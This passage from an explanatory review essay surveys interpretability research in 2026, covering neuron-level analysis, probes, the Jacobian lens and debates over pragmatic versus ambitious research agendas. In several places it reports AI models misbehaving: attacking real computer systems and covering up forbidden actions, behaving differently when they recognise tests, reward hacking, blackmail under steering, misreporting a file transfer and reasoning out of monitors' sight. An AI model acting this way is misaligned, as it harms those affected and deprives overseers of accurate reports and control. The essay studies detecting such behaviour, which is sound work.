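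If networks do this, a single neuron will take part in many unrelated concepts, and researchers have to untangle them before they can study the network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 Goodfire essay by Cammarata, argues that the field's diagnosis of the problem, which Cammarata helped to make, is wrong.

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit where a car detector seemed to spread its information across several dog neurons, as if to store it for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car information from those neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

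The neurons in InceptionV1's last layer also seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and almost none were interpretable. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

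Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which the range of inputs a neuron detects expands step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but acknowledges that the exact numbers depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

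If Cammarata is right, the field wrongly applied a conclusion from small or badly designed networks to large language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly supports this. It found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so its two seemingly unrelated uses have the same effect.

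Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. When a neuron was disabled, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair at best.

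Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's expert neurons, which belong to blocks that the model switches on only for some tokens. Prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model's processing of each token depends mostly on a fairly small set of neurons.

The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how this changes with size. The study covered 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

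| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Each of the 286,000 neurons might still have one clear job, so this doesn't refute Cammarata. But nobody can understand an answer by reading 286,000 labels for every token, however clear they are. The percentage for Goodfire's model also depends on what one counts. Under Goodfire's rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the always-on block is included.

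Researchers have not yet explained complex behaviour with legible neurons, such as why Mythos 5 continued an attack despite signs that its target was real, but they have explained some simpler things. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Both results are useful, but in each case the researchers had the original model for comparison and knew roughly what kind of change to look for.

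### Probes and the Jacobian lens

Probes have had the least trouble with scale, and developers have already built them for Gemini, Claude and Beam. Larger models may be easier to probe, because they usually represent more information about the text. Probes avoid the difficulties of circuits and SAEs mainly because they do much less, since each probe only tests for one thing that someone has chosen in advance.

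The Jacobian lens is more open-ended and still takes relatively little computation. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in an activation h affects the last layer's activations at the same token and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

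J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W × normalised(Jh)

Here W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its last activation into scores for words. Suppose raising one entry of h by 1 raises the score for "fake" by 3 in one context, 1 in another and 2 in a third. The average is 2, so an entry of 1.5 adds 3 to the score, ignoring the normalisation. Averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one sentence.

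Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small combinations can form. When they suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. When they asked the model to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

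The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and removing their representations sometimes exposed misbehaviour. This agrees with the earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5 but isn't independent confirmation, because it relies on the same kind of intervention. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

These results show that the method runs on a commercial model and can reveal things the model's output doesn't. They are weaker evidence about how much the method misses. The basic lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can describe more complicated ideas, but they take far more computation and their descriptions sometimes contain made-up claims.

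### Beyond the next token

An attribution graph explains one token and takes the preceding text as given. That is enough when the answer is a single token, such as "Austin". But if a model reasons for 3,000 tokens before answering, the decisive step may be a sentence near the beginning, and a graph of the final token would mostly show the model using a conclusion already in the text. At one hour per graph, tracing all 3,000 tokens would take a person about a year and a half of full-time work.

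Randomness makes this harder because models usually choose each token by sampling from their probabilities, and one different choice can change everything that follows. Methods that trace small changes through the network can't trace them through a choice between two words, so researchers have to run the model many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. If an intervention raised the rate of cheating from 2% to 4%, they would need about 1,100 runs with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That is easy for short answers but takes a lot of computing for an agent that works for hours.

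When a model uses tools, part of the computation happens outside the network. An agent might run a test, read the error message and then delete the test. No activation contains the error message until the tool returns it. If a researcher changes an activation before the tool call, the agent may run a different command and get a different result. The changed run then no longer matches the original token by token, so it is hard to know which later activations to compare.

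Probes and lenses can still read every token of a long run, although someone has to decide what to do with thousands of readings. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its tracing method would need to improve before it could handle reasoning thousands of words long. Researchers can also intervene on the text. Anthropic's team edited the transcript of Mythos 5's attack and let the model continue from there, which is much like activation patching but with whole messages instead of activations.

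### Who can look inside

Most white-box results on the strongest models come from the companies that built them, because outsiders rarely have the weights. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Templeton and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. For safety and competitive reasons, they also did not disclose the model's size and removed the units from some graphs. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's work on neurons applies to company models with secret architectures, though it is reasonable to expect that some of it does.

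Open models partly make up for this. Kimi K3 is large enough to test whether a tool runs near frontier scale, and Goodfire has studied its neurons and its reward hacking. Anthropic (2025) released software for making attribution graphs of popular open models. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for these graphs, along with Jacobian lens readings.

Open models are also better than closed ones for some experiments. A family of models in several sizes lets researchers measure how a result changes with scale, and anyone can check the work. inneratom-ai published measurements on 23 models only 18 days after Goodfire's technical paper appeared. Outsiders can also train hidden flaws into an open model and test whether auditors find them, as AuditBench does with Llama.

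Hardware limits who can study the largest models this way. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room for activations. The largest model in inneratom-ai's study had 35 billion parameters. Developers who release a model's weights also often don't release its training data or snapshots from during training. Anthropic's researchers needed the training data to confirm why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, and an early snapshot to find out what had changed in Sonnet 4.5.

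## Where research effort should go

Someone starting an interpretability project in late 2026 could try to explain a small open model completely, build better tools for interpreting the largest models, or help a developer with a problem in the next release. *Reverse engineering*, a page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that only the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking networks apart to explain them. If a few dozen people changed direction, the field's mix of work would change considerably.

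### Google DeepMind's procedure

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team described how it now chooses projects and asked others to choose theirs the same way. The team starts with a long-term goal, or "North Star", that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) go well. It then picks a proxy task that it can attempt on today's models. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that difference in a current model.

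The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince a researcher that they had made progress toward the real goal. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. Researchers should therefore keep looking for ways to succeed on the proxy without making progress toward the goal, and change the proxy if they find any.

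The next step is to try the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probes, steering and prefilling. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. The team suggests spending a few days on methods like these and building something new only if they fail.

Some projects start from curiosity instead of a task. The team sets a time limit for these, usually about two weeks, and recommends stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is. When the time is up, the team looks for a task that could test what it found. If there isn't one, it drops the project or extends it once, again with a fixed limit.

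One project the team supervised shows how this can work. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also backtrack reasonably well after the word "Wait". The researchers guessed that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

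The team prefers exploratory projects to start with systems that resemble future ones, such as reasoning models, or with real cases of misbehaviour. It holds work on tiny models and purpose-built model organisms to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over. One commenter thinks this preference should be reversed, since prefilling works on current models partly because they don't check for it, and later models probably will. A model organism trained on information about prefilling might therefore be a better guide to future models than an ordinary current model. This seems right for methods that a model could learn to resist, provided the organism resists them in the way a future model would.

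### The reasons and premises behind it

DeepMind's team changed direction partly because models now cheat, recognise tests and show hints of scheming, so researchers can study problems that used to be hypothetical. Another reason was the team's disappointment with its own work on sparse autoencoders.

The post's stated premises are that the main priority is making AGI go well and that research should pay off within about ten years. The team would give similar advice to people with other practical goals, and it thinks frequent feedback speeds up research even if AGI is 20 years away. The team puts extra weight on the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years.

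The team also expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models, an assumption that matters at least as much as the previous one. If they don't, success on today's proxy tasks may provide little evidence about them. The team accepts that people who expect very different systems would be less excited about its approach, but says the same would be true of nearly all experimental safety research. It grants that more basic research on deep learning might then seem safer, but thinks predicting which findings would carry over would still be hard.

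The evidence for the procedure itself is weak. It comes mainly from successful projects chosen by the people who recommend the procedure, and nobody has checked how many abandoned projects would have succeeded in their third month. The advice to try simple methods first is better supported, because simple methods have often performed better when researchers compared them with alternatives.

### Anthropic's new priorities

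Anthropic's team now does much of the same kind of work for different reasons. Lindsey gives evidence for the concern that models are becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

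Lindsey also points to the growing number of incidents that need explaining. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Someone has to find the cause and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. The team's two applied aims are therefore to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its root cause.

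The team is continuing some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Research on generalisation is clearly practical, since alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to Lindsey. Work on how models think can be further from any application. For example, Anthropic lists a study of why language models sometimes act as though they have emotions. The team has moved away from trying to split a whole network into parts and describe how they all interact.

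DeepMind argues largely that the ambitious programme has disappointed, while Anthropic argues that the need for practical tools has grown. A better successor to the sparse autoencoder would weaken only DeepMind's argument. Anthropic's argument is incomplete, because developers will need something else if written reasoning becomes less informative, but interpretability may not be able to provide it. In Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents, an explanation was urgently needed, but the white-box evidence was inconclusive on its own.

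The two teams also work differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries things until it understands what is going on. It finds objective tasks useful for checking final results but not much help along the way. DeepMind's team thinks this approach suits Lindsey's team, which has good judgement and is often the first to look inside a new frontier model, where there is plenty to find. A graduate student with an open model that hundreds of people have already studied has more reason to set a time limit on exploration.

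### The case for full understanding

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that AI might become extremely powerful within a few years and that people shouldn't deploy such systems without understanding how they work. He hoped for something like an MRI for AI in five to ten years and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

Tools have improved a great deal since the essay, but with 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic's published results are still well short of reliably detecting most problems. In its auditing game, agents with natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation that researchers had planted at most 15% of the time. Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't described.

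The case for complete understanding doesn't depend on that date. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out why a model behaves as it does. A model may agree with a user's false claim because it has the facts wrong, or it may have the correct information and agree to get the user's approval. Its answer could be the same in both cases. Someone who understood the computation could tell which explanation was right, much as a programmer can find a bug faster by stepping through a program than by guessing from its output.

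Gao thinks the ambitious programme is making good progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. For example, OpenAI researchers working on circuit sparsity train small models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each circuit has fewer parts. DeepMind's team acknowledges progress on models built to be interpretable but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

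Full understanding might also help people predict problems. testingthewaters quotes the hope, from an influential 2021 paper, that reverse-engineering could help people anticipate the safety problems of powerful models not yet built. A proxy task is poorly suited to this, because someone has to think of the problem before designing the task. So far, though, reverse-engineering hasn't produced a clear case of such a prediction.

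Commercial interest in the ambitious programme continues. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire held talks about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These talks may indicate where money will go, but they are not evidence that individual neurons are as easy to understand as Cammarata believes.

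Some researchers want to combine the two approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) agrees with the pragmatic side that research needs grounding in real behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something. It presents Predictive Concept Decoders, which learn to answer questions about a model's behaviour from its activations. DeepMind's team does not object to complicated methods like this if they work. It asks only that researchers judge ambitious work like any other, by what it makes possible on a task.

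### Starting from high-level representations

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the ambitious programme more completely. They compare neural networks to the weather, living things and human minds, all of which contain huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what individual neurons contribute.

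They also argue that a paragraph is unlikely to explain a whole advanced model, because the model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, someone could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but most practical questions are narrower. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the useful explanation was that some training examples paired English prompts with answers in another language. This explanation is short because it leaves out nearly everything else the model can do.

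Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, which may well include dangerous behaviour. The objection also applies to DeepMind's approach, because the team is willing to ignore the messier rules inside a network, or to limit their effects without understanding them. That is acceptable for finding the main cause of a known behaviour, but much less so for showing that a model has no dangerous behaviour.

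Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's record. In 2015, researchers began generating images that strongly activate single neurons, but the images were often hard to interpret. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a model's decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from these cases, and from the mixed results from Chinchilla and sparse autoencoders, that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

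They wrote this in May 2025, and the later audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 make their conclusion look too strong. But they recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model. The most widely used success since then, the activation probe, arguably supports that recommendation, because a probe for harmful requests uses such patterns to monitor a model.

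Representation engineering hasn't done consistently well either. Steering with difference-of-means directions scored far below prompting on AxBench, and directions for deception often failed on new kinds of lies. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Anyone who would spend less on circuits because of a poor record should also be careful about steering.

The comparison with the weather also gives some support to studying mechanisms. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but their computer models rely on physical equations for how air moves, heats up and carries water. These equations describe mechanisms at a level that suits the question. Researchers have to find out case by case whether the right level for a neural network is a neuron, a direction or something larger.

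The right level may also lie in between. One reader of the essay described an experiment on a small Llama model trained on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of 15 latents specific to that training, 13 had almost no effect when the experimenters removed them one at a time. When they grouped latents that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single latent. This is weak evidence that the groups are meaningful, because removing several latents would normally do more than removing one. But it does show that researchers can use a tool from the bottom-up programme to study larger patterns.

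### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Under DeepMind's procedure, researchers say in advance why their work will matter. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that this steers people away from important science, because open-ended curiosity drives the most important discoveries and worrying about impact gets in its way. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that they would have done even worse if they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years.

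The commenter also thinks principled understanding is safer to rely on. We may not know that an engineering fix for misalignment works until after we have depended on it, whereas with a scientific theory, we could know beforehand.

Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that many of them together could greatly reduce AI risk. A third asked whether curiosity deserves so much credit, given that it also drove much of the AI progress that now worries people.

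DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may well produce the most valuable discoveries and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team believes too many people already work this way because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic. It describes the two-week limit as a point for making a deliberate decision, and allows longer for slow work such as designing new architectures.

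Newton and Darwin are weak evidence that following curiosity works, because we remember them for succeeding. Many other people followed their curiosity for years and found nothing, and we would need to count them too. DeepMind's examples have the same flaw. It would be better to settle the disagreement by measuring how long good ideas take to show promise. If most do so within a month, a time limit would cut off few of them.

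One project suggests that the limit can be too short. Christina Lu, working with Lindsey, began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two before they noticed a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. This gave them their first task, which was to test whether holding the model to that direction made it more resistant to jailbreaks. Two weeks plus one two-week extension would have given them four weeks. DeepMind's team itself acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task from the start.

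### When the score replaces the understanding

Another worry is that researchers who judge their work by performance on tasks will stop trying to understand models. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh distinguishes two measures of progress, what researchers learn about a model and whether a chosen number improves. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to use both, but yogesh argues that in practice the second takes over because it is easier to read. Working with a model's internals takes extra work, and researchers who do it still have to beat baselines that don't require it. The projects that survive are therefore those that beat the baseline, whether or not researchers learned anything from them.

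Natural language autoencoders are the main example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of an explanation, so they don't reveal a mechanism. Their explanations also contain false claims, which makes them risky to rely on for monitoring. In yogesh's view, the method could therefore fail both at revealing mechanisms and at being useful in practice.

DeepMind's team offers the partial answer that a task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives users can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, and then try that change. In the team's view, a proposed method has to be compared with baselines, but an explanation of a behaviour doesn't need to beat anything. It mainly has to make predictions that could fail and turn out to be right.

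Even a task meant to test understanding can reward other skills. Some solutions to the auditing game amounted to searching the training data, so scores might rise only because auditors had become better at searching.

The claim about extra computation isn't true of probes for harmful requests, which take far less computation than language models used for the same task. Developers use these probes mainly for that reason. Natural language autoencoders may be poor evidence about mechanisms, as yogesh says, but they can still suggest where to look, as they did with the Russian answers. The warning is most relevant to research groups that only fund projects with quick benchmark gains.

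### Writing down a capacity

A stricter version of the pragmatic view would have researchers work on application-linked capacities, meaning things a model does that people can state and measure exactly, and on which a practical decision depends. DeepMind's team doesn't go this far. It uses present-day tasks only to check progress towards a more distant goal, and distinguishes this approach from applied interpretability, where the task itself is the objective.

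"The model recognises that it is being tested" sounds like a capacity but isn't exact enough. It could mean that the model can identify a test when asked, that it thinks about testing without being asked, or that it behaves differently as a result. A developer deciding whether to trust a safety test cares mostly about the last of these, and could write it down like this:

| Part | What the developer specifies |
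|---|---|
| Capacity | The model misbehaves less when a task contains signs that it is a test |
| Inputs | 400 tasks, each in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one |
| Measurement | How closely a method applied to the artificial version reproduces the misbehaviour rate on the realistic version |
| Baselines | Telling the model that the task is real, and leaving the test as it is |
| Decision | Whether a good result on the test counts in favour of release |

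The realistic versions take the most work to make. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to make tests. If developers could easily make every test realistic, they wouldn't need steering. But they could make a limited number of realistic tasks, use them to check whether steering gives the right answer, and then use steering on tests they can't make realistic.

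Suppose the model misbehaves on none of the artificial tasks and on 6% of the realistic ones. On the artificial tasks, it misbehaves 8% of the time when the developer steers it against recognising tests, 1% when the developer steers it with a random vector of the same strength, and 2% when it is told that the task is real. Steering against test recognition then comes within two percentage points of the realistic rate, compared with four for the prompt and six for the unmodified test.

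If we treat the results on the 400 tasks as independent, the standard error of the difference between 8% and 6% is about 1.8 points, so the steered result is consistent with the realistic one. The prompted result is about 2.9 standard errors too low. The developer should also check that the model misbehaves on roughly the same tasks in the steered and realistic cases. If it doesn't, the two rates may be close only by coincidence, and the steering itself may be causing some of the misbehaviour.

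The developer also has to choose the steering vector fairly. In Anthropic's work, several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. A researcher who kept trying vectors until one produced blackmail would be selecting for blackmail. A better method is to choose the vector by how well it suppresses test recognition on one set of tasks, then measure misbehaviour once on another set.

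Finally, the developer should say beforehand what result would change the decision, for example that the test won't count if the estimated rate without recognition is above 1%. None of this establishes what the model believes. A model that recognised every test and behaved the same anyway would not have the capacity as defined here. This definition is adequate for deciding about a release, but not for research into how models represent their situation.

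### Two exact targets with different results

If exact targets make interpretability useful, research with such targets should tend to reach practical use. Misuse detection fits this prediction, since researchers could count false alarms and missed attacks, and leading developers now run probes for it on live models.

Fact editing fits this pattern less well. Its target was just as exact, since the model should give the new answer and leave other answers unchanged. Researchers also had standard datasets, on which editing methods reached success rates above 90%. Yet the main studies of editing don't report any company using it to correct deployed models.

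Part of the explanation is that the usual editing score leaves out the freely written answers and related facts that matter to users, while a probe's score counts the same flags that decide whether a service blocks a request. Editing also changes the model permanently, so its errors can spread to other facts, whereas a probe's mistake affects only how the system handles one request.

Where effort should go also depends on the alternatives to each method. The main alternative to a probe is a language model that costs far more to run. Editing competes with retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning, which both work better when there are many facts to correct, and would have done so even if editing had an exact target.

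The thesis therefore needs two additions. The measurement has to match what the decision depends on, and there should be some reason to expect a model's internals to help more than simpler methods would. The revised thesis fits both cases, but only because the additions came from those cases, so testing it would require new cases.

DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a better-controlled comparison, because the team and the tool stayed the same. The team learned little from months of improving reconstruction, but found through one well-chosen detection task that SAEs did worse than an ordinary probe. This is decent evidence that exact targets help researchers find out when a method doesn't work, but weaker evidence that they help anyone invent a method that does.

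Useful results have also come from work with no exact target. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Researchers also did not set out to measure how often Opus 4.6 inferred a user's native language. In both cases, a developer could use the finding only after someone had turned it into something to measure or check, so an exact target may matter more at the end of a project than at the beginning.

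### Problems that are easy to define

Comparing success rates between problems with and without exact targets can also mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A problem is easy to define when people can agree on examples of it, and they can use those examples to train an ordinary text classifier. So the problems with the clearest targets may be the ones where looking inside the model is least necessary.

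Interpretability researchers may solve more well-defined problems than vague ones because the well-defined problems are easier, not because exact targets make interpretability more useful. Suppose they try ten problems of each kind and solve seven well-defined ones and two vague ones. If methods that use only inputs and outputs would have solved six of the well-defined problems and one of the vague ones, interpretability added one solution in each group.

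Interpretability might help most with detecting deception when a model's words and actions look innocent, but researchers can't confidently label those cases. A rule that allowed only projects with exact targets would push researchers towards obvious lies, which they can often catch by reading the transcript, and away from hidden ones. The rule would look successful because the projects it allowed would keep producing good scores.

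Some problems fall between these extremes. Researchers can sometimes check what an agent did even when its report hides it, for example when the agent says it sent a file it could not open. They can also train a model to solve a problem without writing down its reasoning, then test whether a tool recovers steps they know the model must have taken. In such cases researchers know the right answer, but a monitor that reads only the model's words may miss it. Models like Mythos 5.2 are getting better at working without written reasoning, which makes these problems more urgent and may weaken the baselines that interpretability has often failed to beat.

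To test whether exact targets help, a funder could fix a list of problems in advance, including some that are hard to define. One group of researchers could use any method, while another with equal skill and budget could use only inputs and outputs. AuditBench is the closest test so far. It gives the same agent different tools on the same 56 models, and its black-box tools did best. But all its flaws were planted, and what counted as finding each one was known in advance, so it can't show how the tools would do on a problem nobody has yet defined.
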